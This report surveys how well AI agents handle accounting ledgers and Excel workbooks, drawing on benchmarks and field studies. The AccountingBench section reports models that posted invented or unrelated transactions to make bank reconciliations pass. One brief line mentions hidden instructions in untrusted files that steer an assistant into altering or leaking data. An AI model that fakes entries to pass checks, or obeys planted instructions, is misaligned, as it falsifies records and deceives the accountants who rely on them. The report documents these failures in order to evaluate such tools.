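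Developers might simply have become better at Treasury Bulletins, so for *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, Databricks wrote 90 questions about a different archive, 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first version. Five models averaged 26.0% in the standard harnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 24 percentage points higher in Genie, a harness that Databricks sells and that works from converted text. The best Genie result was 60%. The winner of a competition among 11 academic teams reached 63.3%, so the benefit of a well-designed harness isn't limited to Databricks' product.

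The better harness was sometimes also cheaper. Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $37.36 per attempt in its standard harness, because it kept trying to convert documents, and cost about a ninth as much in Genie. For a firm with a large archive, it probably makes sense to convert the documents once, check the conversion against the originals and reuse the result.

Scores are somewhat higher on more modern material. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests models on the research tasks of financial analysts, and on 19 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.47%, at a cost of $4.83 per test. Finding the information is still a large part of the difficulty. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Sporer, 2026) attributed 48.9% of all failures in its test on financial texts to this problem.

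A model that fails half the questions about a century of Treasury tables may still read nearly every modern invoice correctly, so these scores are not error rates for invoices. They apply better to a request such as "find last year's revised rental cost for all our warehouses", where the agent has to choose among several versions of a number. For that kind of work, the firm should ask for the source page for each figure so that somebody can check it.

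### Accountants who used AI at work

The best-known study of AI in working accounting departments began as a plan for a randomised trial. In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie (2024) proposed to measure how AI affects the quality of accounts, the time accountants spend and their careers. By April 2025 their registration, retitled *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), relied mainly on data from a partner firm, supplemented by an experiment. The change matters because accountants who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, and random assignment would even out such differences on average.

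The partner sells accounting software that uses AI to classify transactions, summarise contracts and flag anomalies. It supplied hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Choi (Stanford) and Xie (MIT) also surveyed 277 accountants. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of them used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it. An economist's blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), points out that nine of the 277 worked for a firm partnered with the researchers and nearly all the rest used the partner's software.

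| Measure | Difference linked to AI use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Whether busier accountants were quicker to adopt AI |
| Billable hours | 21% more | How many of the extra clients came from extra work |
| Working time | 8.5% moved from routine entry to tasks such as client communication and quality checks | Whether the same people spent less time on entry before they had AI |
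| Detail in the general ledger | 12% more | Whether the extra detail was correct |
| Monthly close | 7.5 days faster | Whether these firms already closed faster |

These results are associations because, according to the registration, firms in the field data chose for themselves whether to use AI. A well-run accounting practice may be quicker to buy new software, and it may also have more clients and close its books earlier for other reasons.

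The 55% figure deserves the most caution. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports it alongside the 21% rise in billable hours. Together, the two figures imply about 22% fewer billable hours per client, which would still be a large gain but much smaller than "55% more clients" suggests. The time saved on data entry explains little of the increase in clients. In a 40-hour week, 8.5% is 3.4 hours, enough for about 9% more clients if the accountant spent all of it on new ones. The rest would have to come from longer hours, faster work on other tasks or differences between the accountants who use AI and those who don't.

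The 12% increase in ledger detail doesn't measure accuracy either. Splitting "office costs" into software, stationery and postage gives managers more information if the entries are in the right categories. If the AI records a third of the postage as stationery, the ledger is less useful even though it is just as detailed.

The partnership with the vendor gave the researchers real transactions, which are more informative than accountants' opinions of a product. But firms that tried the software and stopped using it may be missing from the data, and customers of one vendor may differ from other firms. A replication with another company's software, or a completed trial, would make the results much stronger.

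These results may not carry over to large firms. Businesses using AI in the study closed their books about two weeks after the end of the month, 7.5 days sooner than the others. A large firm that already closes in five days can't save that much time. It is also likely to have several ledgers, approval rules and transactions between subsidiaries, all of which can delay the close however fast the data entry is. But a large firm can spread the cost of setting up and testing the system over more invoices. The saving in routine entry seems more likely to transfer than the faster close.

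In the smaller, randomised part of the project, the researchers planned to assign 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to work without it on set tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts, and to survey another 200. The paper includes only preliminary results from a pilot of this experiment, which concern the possible effects of AI errors. So there is still no randomised estimate of the extra clients, the time saved or the faster close.

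The study's findings on doubtful items may be more useful to a firm than its productivity figures. The software showed a confidence score with its suggestions. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score dropped, while juniors were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants might also make the opposite mistake and use the AI's suggestions too little. Juniors gained less from the software overall.

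MIT Sloan reports that accountants generally tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions, even when it suggested diverging categories. Yet 62% of those surveyed said they worried about errors. If a firm gives the review queue to its most junior staff because the work looks routine, its results may match the last column of the threshold table, where reviewers find only 20% of the errors. Most of the errors would then reach the ledger, even though the low scores had flagged the right invoices.

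### Keeping one company's books for a year

In the study's field data, people could correct the software as they went. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, built AccountingBench to test how well models keep the books on their own. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the task is to close the books for a real business, using one year of its finances. Lee's *AI In Accounting* dates the benchmark's publication to summer 2025. The models worked through the year month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with a professional accountant's.

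Penrose reported that the best models were over 95% accurate in the early months but below 85% by the end of the year. Some other models stopped before finishing a single month.

Part of the decline occurs because bank balances and debts to suppliers carry over from one month to the next, so a mistake in January is still there in December unless someone corrects it. If the model leaves a new $2,000 discrepancy in the bank balance every month, always in the same direction, the balance is $24,000 out after a year. If the direction is random, some discrepancies cancel out and the typical gap is about $7,000. Consistent mistakes, such as missing the same bank fee each month, therefore distort the balance much more than scattered ones. The rule for independent steps gives only the chance that something has gone wrong, but here the size of the error also grows.

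The models' response to these gaps was worse than the gaps. When the ledger didn't agree with the bank, some of them made up transactions, or used unrelated ones, to force a match. Suppose the bank balance is $500 lower than the ledger because nobody recorded a fee. If a model posts $500 of invented office supplies, the reconciliation passes and the ledger's bank balance is right, but the ledger now contains a false expense, still omits the fee, and no longer shows the mismatch that would have revealed the problem. The model may have been following its instructions narrowly, since the task was to make the balances agree.

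A firm can make it harder for a model to hide differences in a reconciliation by letting it list and explain them but not create the entries that remove them. Each proposed correction should point to a document, such as a bank notice for a fee, and an unexplained difference should stay on the list until a person has dealt with it. Closing each month properly before the model starts the next keeps errors from accumulating from month to month.

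AccountingBench covers only one company, and the 2025 models it tested are well behind today's. The newer accounting tests come mostly from companies that sell accounting software. Their results are weaker evidence because these companies choose the tasks and have products to promote. GPT-5.4 ranked first in a March 2026 test by one such company, DualEntry, with 77.3% on 101 tasks (Bacudo, 2026, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*). No model reached 85% in a later edition of the test (DualEntry, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*). *Beyond the AI Hype*, by Hapke, Pu and colleagues at DualEntry's competitor Digits, reports that no general-purpose model exceeded 73% in Digits' own January test, and that the Digits system beat both the models and outsourced accountants.

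DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* reports scores above 90% for structured tasks but 50% to 62% for complex workflows. This fits AccountingBench, where the models did well at first but struggled once they had to build on their own earlier entries. A firm that tests a model on a single month of clean records would mostly see the stronger performance. A better trial would cover several consecutive months, carry the model's own closing balances forward and compare them with the real books at the end.

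## Analysing, tidying and editing an existing workbook

Once transactions are in the ledger, staff download them into workbooks to sort, total and report them. Many of these jobs are small, such as adding a column, tidying a list or calculating monthly totals, and a model can do them from a one-sentence request. But the workbook contains other people's formulas, so an edit can do what the user asked and still damage something else in the file.

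### What a single request can improve

Suppose a factory's purchasing workbook has an Orders sheet with 1,200 orders and a Suppliers sheet with the codes, names and payment terms of 300 suppliers. A lookup formula finds an order's supplier code in the Suppliers sheet and returns the payment terms from the same row. Each supplier's terms are stored in one place, so if they change from 30 days to 60, a single edit updates all of that supplier's orders.

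Cleaning a column of supplier names makes totals more reliable, because Excel treats "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" as two suppliers. A model can match the two names without a list of variants, but it may also merge them with Acme Tools Ltd, a different firm. It should therefore put the standard names in a new column and leave the originals beside them.

Restructuring makes a table easier to extend. A budget with a column for each month is easy to read, but adding another year means adding twelve columns and often rewriting formulas. With one row per department and month, staff can filter by either and add new months at the bottom. They can then ask for a chart or a summary, such as spending by department and quarter. A chart can also reveal bad records, such as a month that shows ten times the usual spending because of a misplaced decimal point.

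Asking a model to explain an inherited workbook is a safe way to start, as long as the model doesn't edit the file. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* suggests asking how the workbook calculates a revenue figure. The answer links to the cells involved so the user can check them, but it may leave out a cell that matters. Once checked, the explanation can go on a notes sheet for the next user.

### One request, step by step

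An agent asked to put each supplier's payment terms in column F of the Orders sheet first has to find out what is in the workbook. *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025) describes how Microsoft's agent does this. Because a whole workbook could be too much for the model to process at once, the harness sends it a compact summary of the layout, the values and the links between formulas. The model then requests more detail when it needs it.

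The agent then makes a plan. It finds the supplier codes in column B of Orders and column A of Suppliers, finds the terms in column C of Suppliers and checks that column F is empty. Before filling the column, it tries a formula on the first order:

`=XLOOKUP(B2, Suppliers!A2:A301, Suppliers!C2:C301)`

Excel returns #N/A, meaning that it found no match. The code is the number 417 in one sheet and the text "00417" in the other, and Excel doesn't treat them as equal. The agent converts the number to five-digit text:

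`=XLOOKUP(TEXT(B2,"00000"), Suppliers!A2:A301, Suppliers!C2:C301)`

This correctly returns 30 days, but the formula isn't ready to copy. Excel shifts the ranges down by one row each time, so the copy in row 3 no longer includes the first supplier, and the copy in row 302 includes no suppliers at all. Dollar signs keep the ranges in place:

`=XLOOKUP(TEXT(B2,"00000"), Suppliers!$A$2:$A$301, Suppliers!$C$2:$C$301)`

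The agent fills this formula down the column, lets Excel recalculate and reads the results. Suppose 1,188 orders have payment terms and 12 show #N/A because their suppliers aren't on the list. The agent should report those 12. If it changes the formula to return 30 days when there is no match, the column will look complete, but the terms for those 12 orders will be made up.

According to tmobrien, Microsoft's agent writes small tests of the expected result before it acts, and this produced "double-digit" accuracy improvements in the company's evaluations. Reading the results back after an edit also helps. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a counter whose formula included its own cell. The agent narrowed the range, then recalculated the cell to confirm that the fix worked.

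An agent that edits a file outside Excel needs another program to calculate the formulas. Many agents write formulas with openpyxl, a Python library that can't calculate them, and then open the file in LibreOffice, a free office suite. Sigurðarson's company GRID, which sells a competing calculation engine, found that LibreOffice matched Excel in 87.4% of more than 100,000 test cases. GRID chose awkward cases, so LibreOffice should match Excel much more often on ordinary calculations.

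### Scores on SpreadsheetBench

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard public test of single requests. It contains 912 solved questions from four Excel forums, with each thread rewritten as one instruction. Annotators usually also made two altered copies of the workbook, with complications such as an empty cell where there should be a zero, which gave 2,729 test files in total. The model writes code to answer each question. The grader runs the code on every version of the workbook and compares the resulting cell values with the right answers, which catches solutions that work only on the original data.

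In 2024, GPT-4o got 18% of the test files right and answered 15% of the questions correctly on every version. Copilot in Excel scored about 20% on a small sample. Four Excel experts tried 50 questions, getting 71% of the files right and answering 62% of the questions correctly on every version.

Scores on the full set then rose quickly. Microsoft's agent reached 57.2% in September 2025, and Google later reported 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets. GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026) reported that WPS AI had scored 73.46% and passed the human experts. The claim about the experts is weak because their score comes from only 50 questions and has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

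Many of the questions were also unclear. For *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025), the spreadsheet company Shortcut worked with the benchmark's creators to change 382 tasks and remove 216. Some of these tasks had several valid answers, and others used functions such as TODAY(), whose results change daily. The creators then dropped 296 tasks as too easy, leaving 400. Unclear questions probably explain some of the experts' failures too.

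Scores on these 400 tasks are now above 90%. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* gives the leader's score as 94.25%, and Sigurðarson reports 91.25%. Such small differences could easily be luck. When Sigurðarson's team ran the same agent five times on 100 tasks, 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next word.

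Shortcut's agent averaged 86% per attempt but solved 98.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. The higher figure is little help to someone who doesn't know which attempt was right, but for an important request it may be worth running the agent twice on separate copies of the workbook and investigating any differences. Matching answers could still be wrong, since 14 of the 400 tasks failed in all seven of Sigurðarson's recent runs with one model.

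GPT for Work classed only 11 of its 30 failures as real errors, including a missing dollar sign and an edit that destroyed data. It called the other 19 defensible readings of ambiguous requests. In one, the user wanted to delete "blank rows", which could mean completely empty rows or rows with nothing in column A. The company was judging its own product, so the real error rate is probably between 2.75% of requests (counting only the 11) and 7.5% (counting all 30). An agent acting on a defensible reading can still delete the wrong rows, so it should explain its interpretation before deleting anything.

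These are good results for a tool that took an average of 24 seconds and $0.14 per task. They suggest that agents can now handle most small, clearly described jobs on the first attempt. Office work differs from the forum questions in several ways:

- About 80% of the files in the original test had fewer than 50 rows. GPT-4o's score fell from 21% on files with up to 50 rows to 11.5% on longer ones, although newer models may cope better.
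- People who post on a forum have usually worked out what they need, and the test's instructions average 86 words and specify where the answer should go. A manager who asks for someone to "sort out this sheet" supplies none of that.
- The grader compares values, so a typed number passes just as well as a formula. It doesn't assess charts or formatting either.
- When the answer belongs in a few specified cells, checking those cells won't reveal damage elsewhere. SpreadsheetBench 2, the successor test, also requires all other cells to stay unchanged.

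The scores also don't measure how much time staff save, which a UK trial of Copilot examined on Excel tasks.

### Misunderstood requests and missed errors

*AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 603 tasks based on people's daily work in areas such as finance, sales and human resources. More than a quarter of the tasks involved several files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 59.4% on a single attempt. It scored 68.6% on questions about the data, 67.7% on charts and only 49.4% on tasks that required a finished spreadsheet file. Claude also graded the files, including its own, but its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 95% of the time.

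Newer models would probably score higher, but the failures are still instructive. Misunderstanding the request accounted for 84.8% of Claude's failures on spreadsheet files. In one example, the user asked for a table with three columns (child's ID, indicator and result), but the model gave each indicator its own column. The numbers in such a table may all be correct, but any formula that expects three columns will break.

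Another model had to find one figure in a sheet with several header rows. It failed to locate the right cell and took 4,000 from a summary of the workbook, when the answer was 800. A user could not tell from the number alone that it was wrong. By contrast, most of Claude's chart failures were easy to see because the charts had garbled non-English labels.

Explaining or tidying a workbook also involves noticing existing errors. ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) describes tests by Simon Thorne of Cardiff Metropolitan University. Thorne planted errors in a simple profit and loss statement, and even the models that found some missed others. They missed most of the errors in a harder workbook, whose formulas used names instead of cell addresses. Across all the tasks, the best models got about two-thirds right, and Copilot ranked near the bottom.

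These results date from October 2025, and the tasks included mathematics and logic puzzles, so two-thirds isn't an accuracy rate for everyday requests. The models could solve a puzzle from Thorne's earlier paper but failed when Thorne changed its names and setting, which suggests that they had learned the published answer. That finding may hold for longer than the two-thirds figure. Forum questions are also public, so Ma and colleagues reworded them and moved the tables to make memorised answers less useful, but a firm would still learn more from testing an agent on its own workbooks.

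### A model inside a cell

Microsoft's COPILOT function put a model's answer directly into a cell. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* gives this example:

`=COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories ", A1:A4)`

Excel sent the instructions and the contents of the cells referenced in the formula to GPT-4.1 mini, then put the reply in the sheet. The model had no access to the rest of the workbook. The method suited jobs such as sorting customer comments, which ordinary formulas do badly.

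Microsoft advised against using the COPILOT function for calculations, lookups or financial reporting, and recommended native formulas such as SUM for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". It also warned that the function could return different results when Excel recalculated. For example, if COPILOT classified a taxi fare as travel on Monday and entertainment on Thursday, the travel total would fall even though nobody had changed the records.

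Users could stop this by pasting the results as fixed values. That makes sense for a category, which someone can review once and then keep, but doing the same to a calculated total creates a hardcoded number. The function also had a limit of 100 calls every ten minutes, so classifying 5,000 expenses in separate cells would have taken about eight hours. Passing it a whole range at once used fewer calls.

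The function never left preview testing. Microsoft announced in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) that it would retire the function on 14 September 2026, and directed users to the Copilot side pane. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* objects that a person has to read an answer in a chat pane and paste it into the sheet, whereas a formula updates when its inputs change. For accounting records, that extra review may be an advantage. Office Watch's stronger objection is that Microsoft hadn't made clear what would happen to existing formulas, which is why a monthly report shouldn't depend on a preview feature.

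### Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT as agents in Excel

The side-pane tools can write ordinary formulas that Excel calculates, so the results stay reproducible even if the firm later changes models or cancels its subscription. Copilot can run on GPT or Claude models, so a firm comparing Copilot with the Claude add-in may be comparing different software built around the same model.

The table summarises current guidance from Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, along with details from two announcements, msexcel's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026).

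| Agent | Help with reviewing edits | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Can plan before editing and help the user understand its changes; the user can undo them or view earlier versions | Edits only when Excel is set to calculate automatically; users should avoid it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance |
| Claude | Links answers to cells and warns before overwriting data | Doesn't support macros or data tables; audit-critical calculations need verification |
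| ChatGPT | Asks permission before editing and links to the cells it uses or changes | May not fully support macros; complex formulas may need correction by hand |

Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) promotes the product to finance teams, which seems at odds with the company's warning about finance. Perhaps Microsoft means that Copilot can prepare the figures but people should make the decisions. All three companies tell users to check the output.

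The risk to existing data is more specific to agents. The Microsoft Marketplace listing for ChatGPT warns that the tool may edit or delete content unintentionally. OpenAI recommends duplicating important files first and asking the agent to list the sheets and ranges it plans to change. A separate copy is especially useful for a shared workbook, because colleagues can see Copilot's edits once the user saves them. Anthropic also warns against opening untrusted files with Claude, because a downloaded template or supplier's file may contain hidden instructions that lead Claude to alter or disclose data.

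### How common faults show up

| Fault | What the user may see | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | A plausible total that leaves out the newest rows | The formula's last row comes before the last row of data |
| Numbers stored as text | A total that is too low, because SUM skips them | COUNT finds fewer numbers than there are rows |
| Text codes stored as numbers | Code "00417" appears as 417 | Missing zeros or failed lookups |
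| Pasted values in place of formulas | The right answer for today's inputs | The answer stays the same when an input changes |
| Unrequested changes to other cells | Often nothing unusual | A comparison with the original file |

A wrong range can be hard to notice when the output is formatting instead of a number. In one example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o had to highlight items that appeared in a lookup table, but it ignored every row after the tenth. The items it missed had no highlighting, so they looked the same as items that weren't in the table.

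Formulas can also turn into fixed values without the model choosing to replace them. GRID describes this happening in workbooks with a what-if table, which shows how a result changes under different assumptions. If an agent saves one of these files through LibreOffice, Excel may report a problem and offer a repair that replaces every result in the table with a fixed number. Changing an input and checking that the right results change would expose this quickly.

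That test won't find a deleted note or a changed supplier code. To find those, the user needs to compare the edited workbook with an untouched copy, because the agent's summary may leave out accidental changes.

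## Carrying out workflows of many steps and files

Comparing an edited workbook with an untouched copy works well when an agent has changed one file, but many requests involve several files and steps. If the factory's finance manager asks an agent to "update the purchasing report for March", the agent has to find the right ledger download, total the month's orders by department, take the budget from a second workbook and the freight charges from a PDF, and refresh the charts and the summary page.

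Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so a mistake in the department totals also ends up in the budget comparison, the chart and the summary. The agent also has to choose which files to use. The folder may contain "Budget 2026 final", "Budget 2026 final v2" and a copy emailed after a meeting, and a report based on any of them would look plausible.

Some of the rules may not be written down. Perhaps the department heads agreed last year to leave machinery out of the report, and the only record of that decision is a formula that skips two rows. An employee who has prepared the report for years knows about the decision, but an agent has to work it out from the formula or last month's figures. If it doesn't, the new report will include the machinery.

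### Finch: 172 workflows from real files

*FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on workflows of many steps and files, using material that companies and public bodies had produced for their own use. Most of it comes from Enron, including about 15,000 spreadsheet files and 500,000 emails from 150 executives and employees. The rest comes from investment firms, the World Bank, several governments and a research collection of financial spreadsheets.

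Some of the 172 workflows came from Enron emails. GPT-5 searched for messages that set a goal, such as revising the 2002 allocations, and referred to an attached spreadsheet. Few threads contained both the original file and the finished one, which could serve as the correct answer, so experts often had to find or create the missing file. Other workflows came from successive versions of the same workbook. GPT-5 described what had changed, and experts turned the description into an instruction. For the remaining workflows, experts started from a finished report or financial model and devised a task that would produce it. The annotation took more than 700 hours.

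The 172 workflows involve 1,710 individual sheets, counting repeats, with 27 million cells. There are 956 different sheets in 301 Excel files. A typical workflow covers about 15,000 cells, whereas most of the forum files in SpreadsheetBench had fewer than 50 rows. Only 37 of the workflows consist of a single task, such as a calculation or a chart. When the researchers ran an agent on 20 of the workflows, it needed a median of 14 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a piece of code), excluding two workflows that required long web searches.

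Experts graded each result as a pass or a fail, comparing it with the original file and a reference answer. The result didn't have to match the reference cell for cell, but any critical error, omission or unintended change meant a fail. Software also graded the results by listing the agent's changes and those in the reference answer, then giving both lists and pictures of the sheets to GPT-5-mini. This grader agreed with the experts on 82% of GPT 5.1 Pro's workflows and 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It was a little lenient, as the experts had failed 12 of the 50 Claude results it passed.

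In some of the disagreements, though, the software was right, and the experts had overlooked formulas that an agent had replaced with typed values. The experts were looking for errors and had the correct file open next to the agent's, so an accountant skimming the workbook before a meeting is unlikely to do better.

### Pass rates for short and long workflows

GPT 5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the workflows and took an average of 16.8 minutes on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0%. GPT 5.1 Pro's pass rate was 44.3% on workflows with one or two tasks and 23.5% on longer ones. The last column below shows the expected pass rate if each task independently had a 48.6% chance of success.

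| Tasks in the workflow | Number of workflows | GPT 5.1 Pro's pass rate | Prediction for independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% | 5.6% or less |

Up to three tasks, the pass rate falls much more slowly than the rule predicts, probably in part because the number of tasks is a poor measure of the amount of work. Among the 20 workflows with counted tool calls, those with one task took between 7 and 16 calls, and two of those with three tasks took only 9. The close match in the last row is probably a coincidence. That row has one success in 18 attempts, and most of its workflows also needed web searches, so their length may not be the main reason they failed.

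A failed workflow can still contain useful work. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tested whether agents preserve the rest of an Office file when they edit it. OpenAI's Codex scored 90 out of 100 on several easy tasks and still failed them. Whether a nearly correct file saves time depends on how quickly someone can find the error.

By the break-even calculation used for GDPval, GPT 5.1 Pro would save time overall only if checking its output took less than 44% of the time needed to do the work by hand on the shorter workflows, and less than 24% on the longer ones. That could be hard with eight unfamiliar sheets to check.

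Finch has no score for people on the same workflows, but they would fail some too, given how often inspectors find errors in ordinary workbooks. The models it tested are also about a year old. Newer ones would very likely do better, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.67% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* in October 2026. That test covers building financial models, though, and its scores aren't comparable with Finch's.

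### Wrong cells and a hidden 55 days

Dong and colleagues also recorded the first clear error in each failed workflow. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 35% of failures began with a mistake about formulas, 25% with data taken from the wrong place and 25% with faulty code. Misunderstood requests accounted for 10%, and problems with formatting, charts and other presentation for the remaining 5%.

One of the workflows shows how an agent could easily take data from the wrong place. A summary sheet lists the headcount of 39 departments, and each department has its own sheet with a staff roster. The agent has to check every headcount against the roster, correct the summary, remove departments that no longer exist and add any that are missing. The obvious method is to write a short program that counts the names on one sheet and run it on all 39, but the rosters don't all have the same layout. Suppose the names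 start in row 5 on most sheets and in row 6 on four of them, which have an extra heading. The program would count the heading as a person and add one employee to each of those four departments. The error would be hard to notice, because a headcount of 24 is as plausible as 23, and the agent might replace four correct figures with wrong ones.

The formula example comes from a sheet of natural gas contracts. One column has the name of a gas price index as its heading and a dollar amount for each month, so it appears to show the value of a month's gas. The formula in the fifth row shows otherwise:

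`=$A4*Volumes!B6*Curves!G7 + 25*Volumes!B7*Curves!G8`

The first part multiplies the days in a month by a volume and a price. The second part adds another 25 days, using the volume and price from the next row. The column therefore covers about 55 days, which reflects when payment is due. At a hypothetical $3,000 of gas a day, a 30-day month comes to $90,000 and 55 days to $165,000. An agent that relies on the heading would understate the amount by 45% and carry the mistake into every calculation that uses it.

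According to Dong and colleagues, models tend to rely on displayed values and make too little use of the formulas behind them. A new employee could make the same mistake, but might also ask a colleague why a number is so large. The agent in a test like this has nobody to ask, but in an office it could, and a firm can instruct it to ask whenever a heading and its formula don't seem to match.

### Making an edit and then reversing it

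Finch measures whether a workflow succeeds on the first attempt. A file that staff keep for years goes through many edits, and each may damage something that the next one relies on. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with a test called DELEGATE-52. The test uses edits that can be undone, so the researchers can grade a long series of them without writing out the correct answer to each one.

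One of its files is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference from it is damage caused by the model. The model then does the same with another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, starting from the ledger it has just produced.

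Each split or merge counts as one interaction, and the main test has 20 interactions, or ten round trips. It covers 52 kinds of file, from ledgers and calendars to computer code and sheet music. For each kind, the researchers wrote a program that compares the meaning of the two versions and gives a score out of 100. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Because each kind of file has its own scoring formula, a score of 80 doesn't mean that exactly 20% of the entries are wrong.

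| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Prediction for 20 if every round trip did equal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

The three best of the 19 models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was half. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 after 20 interactions on only 11 of the 52 kinds of file.

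In a separate test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 91.5 on structured records, which include accounting files, and 95.6 on code and configuration files, which include spreadsheets. Both averages cover many other kinds of file, so they are only a rough guide to performance on accounting files and spreadsheets. The spreadsheets were plain text, not Excel workbooks, so the test did not measure damage to charts or to links between sheets.

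GPT 5.4, the newest of the three OpenAI models with the highest scores, dates from March 2026. Models from the second half of the year may lose much less. OpenAI's score after 20 interactions had already risen from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months.

### Why the losses slowed down

The last column of the table applies the rule for independent steps. Gemini kept 96.8% after one round trip, which would leave about 72% after ten (0.968¹⁰), but it finished with 81%. GPT 5.4 lost 20.6 points in the first ten interactions and only 7.9 in the next ten. Its losses continued in a longer run, where its score was 58.7 after 100 interactions.

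The test's design partly explains this. Most of the files had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and repeated edits do less harm. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 repeat a single pair of edits ten times, it finished with a score of 87.1, compared with 66.9 on the same files when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues therefore expect that ten different pairs would have caused more damage than the main results show. An office that asks for something new each week may be closer to that case.

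Differences between files would also slow the average loss. Suppose half the files lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4% on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is 76%, compared with 72% if every file lost 3.2% each time, because half the files are still intact.

Most of the damage behind these averages came from single round trips in which a file lost at least ten points. By the end of the test, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one of these large failures, which accounted for 81% of its total loss. For Gemini, the figures were 38% and 86%. A firm that tries an agent on five edits and finds nothing wrong could easily have missed failures this large.

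For the best models, most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong. In the Claude 4.6 models, missing entries accounted for only about a quarter of the damage. In a ledger, wrong content might be an altered amount, date or category, which counting the entries would not catch.

### Tools, file size and irrelevant documents

In the main test, the model received the files as text and wrote out the new versions in full. It also received several related documents that it didn't need, which for the Hack Club ledger included a list of accounts and the expense reimbursement policy. The researchers then varied the conditions for GPT 5.4.

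| Conditions | Score after 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| With tools for reading files, writing files and running code | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Without the irrelevant documents | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Files of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Files of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The last two rows can be compared only with each other, because they come from a smaller experiment on five kinds of file, including accounting and spreadsheets. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Larger files and irrelevant documents both did far more harm over 20 interactions than over two. The irrelevant documents lowered GPT 5.4's score by less than half a point after two interactions but by more than six points after 20, so they would have seemed almost harmless in a brief trial.

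All four models tested with tools did worse with them, by six points on average after 20 interactions. This is surprising, since a program can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone. One reason is that the models often used the tools to write out file contents themselves instead of editing them with code. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code, and GPT 4.1 only 10%. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The experiment therefore shows that having tools isn't enough, but not that edits made by code are unsafe.

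In the single round trips with GPT 5.2, splitting and merging files and sorting items into categories were weakly associated with lower scores, and local changes to text with higher ones. Edits that required one kind of operation averaged 94.0, and those that combined five averaged 82.6.

### The researchers' clarification

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published after the paper's title attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It notes that the harness was simple and that production systems can reduce the damage with checking loops, specialised tools and human oversight. It also stresses that the test didn't measure whether users got the result they wanted. These caveats don't change the main finding that the strongest models lost roughly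 19% to 34% over 20 interactions.

These figures aren't failure rates for Copilot or any other product, as the clarification rightly says. Few people split a ledger and merge it again ten times, and most would notice if a large part of it changed. But Microsoft gives no measurements of a production system on the same files, so it's unknown how much better one would do. Microsoft sells such systems, which is another reason to want those measurements.

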